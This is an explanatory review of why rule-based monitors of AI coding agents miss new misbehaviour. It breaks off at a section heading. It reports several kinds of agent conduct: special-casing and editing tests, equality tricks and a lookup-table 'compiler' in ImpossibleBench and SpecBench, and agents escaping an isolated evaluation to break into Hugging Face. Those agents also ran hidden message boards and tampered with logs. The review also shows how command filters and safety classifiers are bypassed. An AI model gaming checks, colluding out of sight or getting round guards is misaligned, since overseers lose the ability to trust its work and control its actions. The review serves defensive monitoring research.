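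Cohen and Evans seem to disagree about whether behavioural detection can be perfect. Cohen argues that it is undecidable too, because a compiler spreads a virus only when it receives certain inputs, and recognising those inputs means recognising a virus from its code. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behavioural detector could not be perfect, and says the challenge is to define malicious behaviour precisely without blocking useful programs. Evans's position fits command filters better, because a filter can test each action against a stated condition just before it happens. The test doesn't depend on what the program would do on other inputs, but somebody still has to state the condition.

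A catch-all rule such as "the agent must not do anything the user would object to" can also miss behaviour that nobody has described. To make the rule computable, the team would have to list what users object to.

Undecidability matters more when a rule concerns the general behaviour of submitted code, for example whether a repair works for all inputs. Even then, someone first has to define "works". Rules usually miss new kinds of misbehaviour in trajectories, such as a copied fix or a download from an unexpected place, only because nobody has defined them.

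### Facts outside the record

A rule can also fail when the people who wrote it knew exactly what to look for. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a database table called `orders_old`, but only after a colleague has confirmed by phone that the backup is complete. In one run the agent deletes the table after the call, and in another it does so before the call. If the log contains neither the call nor the time of the command, the two trajectories can be identical. Any rule, however well worded and however much computing power it uses, must then return the same verdict for both and be wrong about one of them.

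The missing fact is often the user's intent. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces advertisements in web pages. The same code could be malware, an ad blocker that the owner installed on purpose, or a trade-off that the owner knowingly accepted.

Lunghi and colleagues measured what can happen when a rule does not take the task into account. In BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, the task specification requires each server to listen on the address `0.0.0.0`, which makes it reachable from other machines. A Semgrep rule flags this setting as a security risk. The researchers passed the alerts to the models as they wrote the code and told them to put the task first, but the models still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. Applications that accepted connections only from their own machine were unreachable, so they failed their tests. The missing information caused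 false alarms here, but it can also cause misses, for example when a user has forbidden a normally routine package upgrade and the rule checks only the diff.

Rules can also miss behaviour because nobody recorded the evidence. Another of Coverity's laws is "You can't check code you don't see". Coverity's makers found it surprisingly hard to work out which files belonged to a customer's program, and they eventually intercepted every request that the build process made to the operating system. Similarly, a coding agent's trajectory that contains the command `python fix.py` does not show which files the script changed unless the harness records that separately.

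When the problem is missing information rather than a missing specification, a team can add the task description, the user's permissions and the time of each command to the record, and then write a rule that uses them. But some relevant facts, such as a spoken agreement, may never be logged.

### Two patches with the same form

Suppose two projects each contain a function for the factorial of *n*, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, with the factorial of 0 defined as 1. In the first project, the whole function is `return n * factorial(n - 1)`. It calls itself endlessly, because nothing tells it where to stop. A user reports that `factorial(0)` crashes and should return 1. The agent adds two lines at the top:

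```python
if n == 0:
    return 1
```

This repair is correct. The new lines handle the case where the calls should stop, so the function now also works for 1, 2, 3 and so on.

In the second project, the function multiplies the numbers in a loop, but the loop ends one step too early. A user reports that `factorial(5)` returns 24 and should return 120. The agent adds:

```python
if n == 5:
    return 120
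```

The reported example now works, but `factorial(6)` still returns 120 instead of 720. The agent wrote a special case for the reported input and did not fix the bug.

The two additions have the same syntax tree: a condition compares `n` with a number, and the branch returns another number. Any rule that checks only this form must classify them the same way. The table shows how several possible rules would classify four patches. One is a reworded version of the hack, `return {5: 120}.get(n, result)`, which uses a dictionary to return 120 when `n` is 5 and the faulty result otherwise. Another is ordinary code for the length of a month, `if month == 2: return 28`, which the agent wrote after a report that month 2 should have 28 days in a non-leap year.

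| Rule | Hack for 5 | Hack as dictionary | Correct case for 0 | Code for February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text of the hack for 5 | Flagged | Missed | Passed | Passed |
| New branch that compares an input with a number and returns a number | Flagged | Missed | False alarm | False alarm |
| The same, with an exception for comparisons with 0 | Flagged | Missed | Passed | False alarm |
| Any new number that also appears in the bug report | Flagged | Flagged | False alarm | False alarm |

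The narrowest rule raises no false alarms but misses the reworded hack. The broadest catches both versions of the hack but also flags both good patches. An exception for 0 creates a new gap, although it seems to help. For example, a function for powers of two might wrongly return 0 for every input. If a user reports only that 2 to the power 0 should be 1, the agent can add the same code that correctly repaired the factorial function, `if n == 0: return 1`, and leave every other answer wrong.

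Testing the two factorial patches on other inputs can tell them apart. For example, a program could check that `factorial(n)` equals `n * factorial(n - 1)` for every *n* from 1 to 20. The first patch passes, while the second fails at *n* = 2. But this test works because somebody has written down the definition of a factorial. A typical bug report for a web application includes one example and no formula for the correct behaviour in other cases.

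Cohen shows the same problem with a virus that marks infected files by putting `1234567` on their first line. A program can detect that virus perfectly by looking for the marker, until the virus's author changes it to `123456`. He concludes that each virus can be detected by some scheme, but that someone can write a virus to get around any given scheme.

An agent may avoid a pattern without fixing the problem, even when it isn't trying to hide anything. When Lunghi and colleagues guided models with analyser alerts on RiskyPy, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons with unguided models. A separate security assessment by a language model found a significant improvement in only 2 of the 12. That result is less certain, because the language model agreed with each of two human experts only about 73% of the time.

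### Can proofs or model reviewers avoid the problem?

Sound analysis does not need a list of bad examples, which gives it an advantage over text patterns. For example, a sound checker for the rule "no data from a web request may reach `eval`" covers every route through the program, including routes that nobody has thought of. Rules can therefore catch new variants if their authors define the class of behaviour well.

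But someone still has to define the class. A proof that web data never reaches `eval` doesn't show whether the agent copied its patch from a later commit. Even a complete specification of what the program should do would not catch the copying, because the copied patch is correct and would satisfy it. Allow rules also need a specification, but of what is permitted rather than of misbehaviour.

A language model that reviews the change isn't limited to a written list, but it is still a program, so Rice's theorem applies to it as much as to a static analyser. Random variation in its answers doesn't get around the theorem. If a reviewer gave the right verdict more than half the time for every possible program, another program could work through all its random choices and return the majority verdict. That program would decide the property exactly, which the theorem rules out.

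Any advantage of a model reviewer must therefore come from inferring what nobody stated. Given the second factorial patch, a model could use what it learned about factorials in training to work out that `factorial(6)` is still wrong, even if no rule mentions factorials or special cases. It could also infer from the task description that the user wanted a minimal change, which a rule would struggle to do. Researchers can test how much of the difficulty lies in this inference by telling a reviewer which property a change violates and checking whether its verdicts improve. But a model could not distinguish the two deletions of `orders_old`, because it would receive the same record both times.

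## What have rules been shown to miss?

To count the cases a rule misses, researchers need to run it on cases they identified as bad in some other way, for example because a hidden test failed or because they planted the fault themselves. Most of these measurements concern ordinary mistakes or security vulnerabilities, not cheating, but they show what makes a fault hard for a rule to match.

### Failed repairs that triggered no rule

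*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based monitor called LivePlan on mini-swe-agent, a simple coding agent that acts only through shell commands. LivePlan assigns each of the agent's actions to a phase of the work. Its rules fire when the agent skips a phase, stalls in one or loops through the same actions. A language model then writes advice for the agent, and if the problem is severe, LivePlan also blocks the agent's next step.

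Even with this monitor running, the agent failed 152 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of bugs from popular Python projects. In 35 of those failures (23%), no rule fired. Two experts read the 35 trajectories and sorted the errors into three categories. The agent either edited the wrong part of the code ("wrong repair target"), found the right part but wrote faulty code there ("incorrect repair logic or implementation"), or fixed only some of the problem ("incomplete repair").

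Wang and colleagues call these errors misbehaviour, but they use the word for any step that leads an agent astray. These errors are mistakes in reasoning, not cheating, because the agent was attempting the task.

An example from another part of the study shows why such mistakes are hard for rules to catch. In a Django task, deleting a database record that nothing else depends on was supposed to clear the record's identifier. Django has a standard route for deletions and a faster one for records like these, but the agent added its fix to the standard route. An agent can make this mistake while reading, editing and testing in a normal order, so a rule about loops and skipped phases would not catch it.

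LivePlan's true miss rate could be higher or lower than 23%. At least one rule fired in each of the other 117 failures, but it may have fired because of a loop while the real fault was elsewhere. The 23% also leaves out any tasks that the agent solved because a rule fired in time. The paper doesn't report how often rules fired in the 148 successful runs, so the rules' precision is unknown.

Wang and colleagues also compared several monitors on two agents, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved far fewer tasks unaided. The table shows how many of the 300 tasks each combination solved.

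| Monitor | mini-swe-agent | Moatless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 72 |
| LivePlan's rules with fixed messages | 72 | 77 |
| LivePlan's rules with advice from a model | 80 | 106 |
| Cadence, a model that reads the trajectory | 127 | 119 |

The two versions of LivePlan use the same rules, but one sends the agent fixed messages and the other sends advice from a model. On Moatless, the fixed messages added only 5 solved tasks, while the model's advice added 34. The difference was much smaller on mini-swe-agent. A rule can detect that an agent is stuck in a loop without identifying the cause, and on Moatless most of the benefit seems to have come from identifying the cause.

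LivePlan came closer to Cadence on Moatless, where the difference was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents' tools partly explain this. Moatless gives its model 11 tools with fixed purposes, such as searching or running tests, so a program can easily tell what each action is. In mini-swe-agent, every action is a free-form shell command, and the same operation can be written in many ways. This explanation is plausible, but the agents differ in other ways, and the researchers had to write a separate set of rules for Moatless.

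Cadence checks the agent's recent steps at intervals, and checks more often after it finds a serious problem. Experts identified 112 solved tasks in which the agent would probably have failed without Cadence's correction. Of these, 81 involved reasoning errors and 31 involved misused tools, so a monitor can catch some mistakes that leave no pattern in the agent's actions. But Wang and colleagues also examined 284 tasks that failed for reasons other than running out of steps, and attributed 164 of these failures to Cadence, mostly because it misdiagnosed the bug or gave poor advice.

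### Vulnerabilities in patches that pass their tests

Rules should catch security vulnerabilities more easily than reasoning errors, because many vulnerabilities have published descriptions and ready-made checks. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on patches that passed the project's tests but contained a planted vulnerability. Two static analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, checked the patches first. Four language models then received the analysers' findings and judged the same patches.

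| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 29.3% | 20.5% | 10.4–13.2% |
| Semgrep | 49.5% | 53.4% | 31.6–39.6% |
| GPT-4o | 53.2% | 58.8% | about 42% |
| DeepSeek-R | 55.1% | 61.4% | about 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.2% | 62.0% | about 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% | 65.0% | about 49% |

Accuracy is the share of all patches that a detector classified correctly, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Trad and colleagues report the analysers' recall as a range over the three models that wrote the patches. They don't report the judges' recall, but accuracy and F1 allow an estimate if the test set contained every vulnerable and every ordinary patch that passed its tests, or about 1,160 vulnerable patches and 300 ordinary ones. Under the same assumption, estimates of the analysers' recall closely match the published figures.

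Trad and colleagues describe the judges' average accuracy of 55.4% as only slightly better than a 50-50 chance. That comparison is misleading if about 80% of the patches were vulnerable, because flagging every patch would then be about 80% accurate. The judges rarely flagged an ordinary patch but missed more than half of the vulnerable ones, a pattern that random guessing would not produce.

The judges' recall was only moderately higher than Semgrep's, even though they had Semgrep's findings to work with. They also raised more false alarms. Judging by the scores, they flagged about 5% of the ordinary patches, while the two analysers flagged almost none. If only 1% of patches were vulnerable, a judge with 45% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 8%. Semgrep's precision could be much higher, but 300 ordinary patches are too few to show how much. Semgrep also raises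 some false alarms, as in the earlier example of the network setting that BaxBench required.

Semgrep's recall varied with the type of vulnerability. It was much higher for patches that ran commands supplied from outside or rebuilt stored objects unsafely, because such code usually calls a recognisable function. It was lower for path traversal, where a program can be made to reach files outside the intended folder, and for denial of service, where an input makes the program use up its time or memory. In those cases each operation may be ordinary, and the danger comes from how the program uses it. Recall for weak hashing, the use of an outdated method to fingerprint sensitive data, was in between.

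Trad and colleagues conclude that the rules' coverage may be the main problem. This fits the results on two of Lunghi and colleagues' benchmarks, where the same analysers had very different recall.

The judges did better than Semgrep on path traversal and denial of service, but worse on the vulnerabilities with recognisable function calls. Their input included Semgrep's warnings, so they probably dismissed some correct ones. When they also received the task description, their average accuracy rose to 65.9%, because they could compare what the task required with what the patch added. Even then, they often accepted the planted code as part of an ordinary fix or feature.

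Rules could find these vulnerabilities when the rule writers knew exactly what to look for. To label the patches, Trad and colleagues wrote a program that checked each one for the vulnerability they expected. It looked for the outside input, the dangerous operation and a connection between them and the repaired code. They then ran the patched code to confirm that the vulnerability worked. They acknowledge that the program may miss unusual variants, but its success suggests that Bandit and Semgrep missed many patches because they lacked suitable rules, not because rules can't detect such code.

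General rules are harder to write for faults in logic. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses prewritten static rules only as an aid when checking benchmarks for flaws, because they miss many errors in scoring logic.

### Old signatures against new attacks

Intrusion detection allows a more direct test of old rules on new behaviour, because researchers can run a rule set from a known date on attacks that became known only later. In *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, Holm (2014) ran 356 severe attacks against an old official rule set for Snort, a program that compares network traffic with signatures. Snort detected an average of 54% of the 173 attacks that were already known when the rule set appeared, and 17% of the 183 that were new to it.

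Old rules can therefore catch some new attacks, because attackers reuse familiar components. In *Variables influencing the effectiveness of signature-based network intrusion detection systems*, Sommestad, Holm and Steinvall (2022) describe the new attacks that Snort detected. Some requested files or commands already known to be sensitive. Others contained a run of instructions that do nothing, or interacted with a login mechanism. A signature for one of these features can fire even if the rest of the attack is unfamiliar. An agent's new cheat can trigger an old rule in the same way. For example, a rule that matches `git log` could flag the Poolside agent's command.

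The 17% is probably too high for new kinds of misbehaviour. Holm counted an attack as new if the rule set didn't cover it, and many such attacks may have been variants of familiar ones. Some of the signatures that caught them were also prone to false alarms or easy to evade. Holm's conservative estimate, which allows for these problems, is 8.2%.

The difference between 54% and 17% may partly reflect the attacks themselves, because Holm compared one group of attacks with another. Sommestad and colleagues ran the same attacks against older and newer rule sets. They used 267 attack programs, with different targets and settings, and 12 Snort rule sets from two publishers. In 20,064 comparisons, they paired a rule set from before an attack became public with one from afterwards. In 2,405 of these, only the newer rule set detected the attack, and in 48, only the older one did. Knowledge of the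 attack therefore raised detection by about 12 percentage points, far less than the 37 points in Holm's test.

Which rules were switched on made a larger difference. Publishers ship many rules switched off, possibly because they are outdated or raise too many false alarms. With the default rules, the two publishers' sets gave a top-priority alert for 39% and 31% of attacks. With every rule switched on, these figures rose to 87% and 74%.

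However, some of that increase came from the test set-up. Several general rules from one publisher fired on every attack against a web browser because of how the test browser identified itself, and they would presumably also fire on harmless traffic from that browser. Some hits were therefore coincidences, as a hit on FrogNano's harmless history search would be, so counting every flagged attack as a success can overstate how well the rules recognise attacks.

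### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Unlike the failed repairs on SWE-bench Lite, what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 was clearly misbehaviour, and the company had not foreseen it. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in an environment that was meant to be isolated from the internet, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The agents reached the internet anyway and, between July 11 and July 13, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the actions as unintended and as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation tasks.

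The agents had also built a message board on an internal service that OpenAI had let them use to install software packages. In May, agents working in separate environments began leaving notes for one another there, at first to ask for missing files. They posted the notes with a login OpenAI had given them, so they didn't have to break into anything.

OpenAI's report gives the following account of what people and monitoring tools noticed:

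| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| June 27 | A security monitoring tool, then incident responders | Scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to an evaluation whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
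| July 5 | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | Signs that an intruder had administrator control of the package service, which had stopped working the night before | OpenAI took the service offline and restricted access, then resumed evaluations on July 7 |
| July 19 | OpenAI | Suspicious internal activity | OpenAI investigated |
| July 20 | OpenAI, after contacting Hugging Face | A probable link to the break-in | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began to contain the activity |

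OpenAI thus had at least three warnings before the break-in. Two began with alerts about familiar symptoms (a network scan and a service failure). Nobody needed to have foreseen a message board for these alerts to fire, much as Snort's old signatures could fire on familiar parts of new attacks.

Understanding what the alerts meant was harder. Responders had found the message board by investigating the June alert, but in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the board or its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

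Because there were early warnings, the incident is weak evidence that monitoring misses unforeseen behaviour altogether. A detector can fire correctly and still not prevent harm if nobody recognises how serious the behaviour is. LivePlan's rules had a similar limitation on Moatless, where a fixed message about a loop helped much less than advice about its cause.

The early July restrictions also failed to end the behaviour. On July 8, agents created a new message board, in a different form, on the package service. OpenAI dates its next detection to July 19, six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the login details the agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

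OpenAI claims that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The models in these evaluations ran without the company's deployed cyber safeguards or its automatic review systems, so the incident did not test either.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt later spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the agents' behaviour, and they describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

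Their investigation did not cover the events of May, so the account of what OpenAI's internal team noticed then comes from OpenAI alone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. Wijk and colleagues give a longer range, from June 26 to July 13.

Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used the unsanctioned message board between July 7 and July 13. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and some attempts involved tampering with logs. If an agent alters a log, a rule that checks only that log can miss even misbehaviour that the rule describes exactly.

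## Can a rule stop a method it has never seen?

A rule can describe how an action looks or what it has to affect. A search for `git show` in a trajectory can catch an agent that reads the fix from a later commit, but it misses one that downloads the same fix with `curl`. A team could instead delete the later commits from the agent's copy of the project and run the agent on a machine with no network connection. Removing the connection stops `curl`, a Python script that opens its own connection, and download tools that nobody has written yet.

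Suppose that every way of causing some harm requires a certain kind of operation, such as opening a network connection. A guard that blocks every operation of that kind will then prevent the harm, even by methods nobody has thought of. The rule's author doesn't need to list the methods, but must be right that none of them avoids the guarded operation and that the agent cannot alter the guard.

### Checking every access

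Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes protection as a wall around each thing that needs it, with a guarded door. Their principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They warn that it is hard to prove a system prevents all unauthorised use, because the proof must show that the designer anticipated every threat. A wall makes this easier, since the designer has to anticipate only the ways through it.

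In practice, isolation often has gaps. Le and colleagues blocked Claude Code's two web tools by name, but they point out that an agent with a shell can still run `curl` or `git fetch`. None of the benchmarks they surveyed cuts off the network itself. An earlier version of their harness ran the agent with administrator rights to avoid permission errors during builds, so the agent could read a folder that held the grader's files. It found the location of the official patch in a configuration file there, and its edits matched that patch exactly.

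Intrusion detection applies the same idea to attacks that no signature describes. UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* notes that the vulnerabilities attackers exploit are often subtle and hard to find. Ko and colleagues developed an approach in which people write down what a program may do, then compare its recorded operations with that specification. They applied it to privileged programs, which run with extra rights even when an ordinary user starts them. For example, a program for changing passwords has to write to the password file but doesn't need to start a shell. If an attacker makes it start one, the program violates its specification, whichever flaw the attacker used.

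A coding agent's allowed behavior is much harder to specify than a password program's. The agent's job is to write and run new code, so a list of everything it may do would be either endless or very loose. It is easier to specify which resources the agent can reach, such as files and network addresses.

### A deny rule on commands

CNCF, a foundation for open-source infrastructure software, describes an experimental tool called Prempti that checks each action a coding agent requests before the action runs. Prempti allows the action, denies it or asks the user. One of its published rules targets commands that send text straight into a shell, a common way to run malicious code from the internet. The rule denies any shell command that contains `| bash`, `|bash`, `| sh`, `|sh`, `| zsh`, `|zsh` or `bash <(`.

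Applying those conditions to five commands, with `$URL` standing for a download address, gives these results:

```text
curl $URL | bash                denied
curl $URL | sudo bash           no match
curl $URL | python3             no match
curl -o a.sh $URL; bash a.sh    no match
cat release.zip | sha256sum     denied
```

The three commands that don't match also run downloaded code. The last command only computes a file's fingerprint, but it matches because `| sha256sum` begins with `| sh`. Better patterns could correct the three misses and the false alarm, and other rules in Prempti's default set might catch some of the misses. But an agent could still write the command another way.

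Prempti also has rules about effects. One denies reading or writing files in `~/.ssh/`, where people keep login keys. But Prempti checks only the actions that the agent declares, not what the resulting programs do. CNCF explains that if an agent compiles a program and runs it, the rules apply to `gcc main.c -o main` and `./main` but not to anything `./main` does. That program could read the login keys without triggering the rule. A rule about an effect must therefore be enforced where the effect happens. CNCF recommends using Prempti in addition to a sandbox, an environment that restricts what programs inside it can reach.

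### Allow rules on connections and files

Ordinary programs can open files and network connections only through the operating system, so that is a better place to enforce the rules. If a team lets the agent's container connect only to one package server and write only to `src/` and a temporary folder, each `curl` command in the examples above fails unless its address is on that server, whatever follows the download. The fingerprint command runs normally.

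An allow rule on commands gives much weaker protection. Suppose it permits only `pytest`, which runs Python tests. The agent can write a test that deletes files or opens a connection, and then run it with `pytest`. Coding agents need to run code they have just written, so almost any useful list of commands lets them run arbitrary code.

Allow rules also fail more safely. If somebody forgets an entry on an allow list, the system refuses legitimate work and people soon notice, whereas a forgotten entry on a deny list lets the action through, perhaps without anyone noticing. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore recommend refusing access by default and listing the exceptions.

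Le and colleagues found a safety check that allowed commands when it failed. Claude Code sent each shell command to a smaller model to classify its safety. Their set-up did not connect to that model, so each request timed out after about two minutes, and Claude Code then allowed the command. The agent's log did not show the failure, and the researchers noticed it only because the runs were strangely slow. This check was a language model, not a rule, but a rule engine can also stop responding, and the system's default then determines whether the command runs.

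### What allow rules cost

Tight permissions also block legitimate work. Le and colleagues mention agents that cannot install the packages a build needs and so seem less capable than they are. Their harness replaces a project's history with a single commit, which removes the later fix but also the older commits a programmer would read to investigate a regression. Removing only the later commits would preserve the older ones, but the cleaning has to be thorough because Git can keep copies of deleted commits for some time.

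A team can avoid blocking good work by having the system ask a person to approve any action that is not on the list. Suppose an agent takes 53 steps per task, as FrogNano did on average, and one step in ten needs approval. A developer who runs 20 tasks a day would then get about 106 requests a day. Nearly all would concern harmless actions, so a developer who approved every request without reading it would almost always be right. This calculation uses assumed rates and does not measure how developers behave. But it fits Axelsson's evidence that operators stop trusting alarms that are usually false, and Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that protection must be easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly.

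Remembering earlier approvals would reduce the number of requests, but Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about reusing the result of an old check. Suppose a developer approves `python fix.py` and tells the tool not to ask again. If the agent later rewrites `fix.py`, the stored approval still allows it to run the file, even though nobody has read the new code.

CNCF suggests running Prempti in monitor mode first, where it logs its verdicts without enforcing them. After a few sessions, the team can use the log to find and adjust rules that would have blocked routine actions. This reduces interruptions, but rules adjusted to fit those sessions may not suit later work.

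### Protecting the tests

Tests are easier to protect than a whole system because a team usually knows which files contain them. If the agent can edit those files, it can change a failing test until it passes. Making the files read-only prevents this, unless the agent can make them writable again. The agent may still be able to add a settings file such as `conftest.py` that changes which tests run.

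A team can also restore the original test files just before grading, as FrogNano's harness did. But this covers only the files on the list, and careless grading can penalise honest work. For one bug in the web framework Fiber, the agent repaired the code correctly and extended an existing test. The official fix had changed the same test, so the two sets of edits conflicted when the grader tried to add the official version, and it recorded a failure. Le and colleagues report that such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. They now restore every file that the official tests change before adding those tests.

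Neither measure stops an agent from reading the tests and writing code that satisfies only those tests. Hidden tests do, as long as the agent can't access them. In Le and colleagues' earlier harness, the folder with the official patch also contained the tests the grader would use.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) compared these levels of access in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written description. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. In a second version of each task, they kept the original test and added a contradictory one. They told agents to follow the description and to stop if the tests were faulty. They discarded any altered SWE-bench Verified test that the official patch or an empty patch could pass, which left 349 tasks.

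Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating, although a pass doesn't show what the agent intended. An agent might honestly decide that the test is a better guide to what the user wants.

With full access to the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. The agents used four methods:

- They edited the tests.
- They wrote special cases for the tested inputs.
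- They counted calls or stored other information, so that the same call could return different results.
- They changed how values compare, so that a wrong answer counted as equal to the expected one.

In a Django task, for example, the tests required one error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 put the error code in an object that compares equal to any string, so both tests passed.

The researchers made the test files read-only and restored them before scoring, which stopped the edits. This worked particularly well against models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods on the contradictory tests, and each of the four methods made up more than 14% of their cheats. Three of the four change only the program's own code, so locking the test files doesn't stop them.

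Hiding the tests cut the pass rate on impossible tasks to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, probably because tests often contain details that the description leaves out. Read-only access to the tests avoided most of the drop on ordinary tasks. The near-zero rate follows largely from the design, since an agent can't aim for a wrong answer it has never seen. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from code that accepted several possible behaviours. Hiding tests removes the opportunity to cheat in this way, but the result doesn't show that it makes agents less inclined to cheat.

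Zhong and colleagues also let agents end the task and ask for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. These models are from 2025, but the problem remains, since the newer models that Roth and colleagues tested still passed most of the impossible tasks they were given.

### Misbehaviour made only of permitted effects

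A coding agent has to be able to write source code, and the operating system can't distinguish a good source file from a bad one. A guard that checks only effects will miss any misbehaviour that needs only permitted effects. The agents that built a message board inside OpenAI used a package service they were allowed to use, so a rule allowing that service would have let their notes through.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in ordinary code. Agents attempted 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. They could see one set of tests, which mostly checked features one at a time. A second, hidden set checked combinations of the same features.

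One task was to write a compiler for C, a program that translates C code into a form a machine can run. The agent, Codex, used GCC, an existing compiler, to get the outputs of the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" computed a hash of the input program, looked it up in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

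An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the attempts chose the table because its visible score was higher. The tests were intact, so making the test files read-only or restoring them would not have changed the outcome.

Hidden tests would have missed a different shortcut, in which the agent's compiler simply called GCC on every input. If GCC was available during grading, that compiler would have passed nearly every hidden test too, because its outputs would have been right. A rule that allowed only approved programs to run during grading would have stopped it. A team therefore needs checks on effects as well as results to catch both kinds of cheating.

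Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the visible and hidden pass rates the "reward hacking gap". The name is too strong for many of their cases, since they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not use columns from a joined table. That looks like an honest failure. Tests of combinations may also be harder to pass, even for an agent trying to do the task properly.

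Showing agents more tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of combinations, the gap for the database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed.

### What a passed test proves

The same problem appears in repairs of security bugs, where a grader often checks only whether one known input still crashes the program. *PatchBench* (2026) examines a benchmark graded this way, SEC-bench, on which Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks. *PatchBench* warns that a passing patch may only suppress the observed crash, or may break something else the program should do.

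Le and colleagues at Northwestern University measured how often a patch that stopped a crash was also one the original developers would recognise as a repair. They collected 112 bugs from 84 projects, each with an input that caused the failure, the project's existing tests, and the tests the developers had added with the official fix. Three Claude models then tried to fix all the bugs.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed developers' new tests |
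|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' new tests. That gap is still large, but it has been narrowing. From the oldest model to the newest, the pass rate on the developers' tests rose by 16.9 percentage points, while the rate of stopped crashes rose by 12.5. Le and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their claim that results on those tests improved much more slowly than results on the crash.

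A patch can pass the crash check and still reject valid input, as a bug in PHP shows. The function `range()` crashed when it received a number and an empty list. The developers corrected the way it recognised types. Another plausible patch makes it report an error unless both inputs are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but the second also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only the developers' new test distinguishes the two patches.

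Giving the agent more information about a failure can raise its score more than it improves the repair. For each of the 62 bugs in the language Go, the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.0 a short program that triggered the bug. The share of bugs for which its repair stopped the failure rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share for which the repair passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

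A patch can fail the developers' tests without the agent having misbehaved. The agent may have misunderstood the intended design, or the tests may accept only one of several reasonable repairs. The percentages come from single runs on a small set of bugs with unusually good tests, so they may not carry over to other projects.

A passed test proves only that the code gave the expected result for that input, in that environment, on that run. Any number of programs can pass the same tests and differ on every other input, and one of them is a lookup table of the expected results. Hidden tests can support a broader claim if they are a random sample of the inputs that users will supply. SpecBench has an average of 93 hidden tests per task, but people chose them to cover particular combinations of features, so they are not such a sample. If they were, passing all of them would show with 95% confidence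 that a program fails on no more than about 3% of inputs. Even a random sample would miss anything the tests don't measure, such as whether the program sends a copy of the user's data elsewhere while returning the right answer.

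## Do language-model reviewers catch what rules miss?

A program that secretly copies the user's data can pass every test of its output, but someone reading the code may notice an extra network call and question it. They can do this without a rule against that call, as long as they have an idea of what the program is supposed to do. A model reviewer can do the same, because its input can include the task as well as the code change.

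*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) uses a typical model reviewer, called a judge. The judge's prompt contains the problem statement, the agent's final code, a list of common cheats (such as reading the expected answers from a test file) and an instruction to look for any other signs of reward hacking. The judge writes its analysis, then returns a short record with two yes-or-no answers (is this reward hacking, and is it a heuristic?), a confidence between 0 and 1, the type of cheat, the evidence and an explanation.

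The open question about other signs lets the reviewer flag signs that aren't on the list. For example, if the task was to write a C compiler, a reviewer with that context can infer that Codex's table of stored outputs won't translate new programs, even if no rule mentions tables. But the reviewer's verdict depends on how accurately it infers the purpose of the task.

### Three detectors on the same programs

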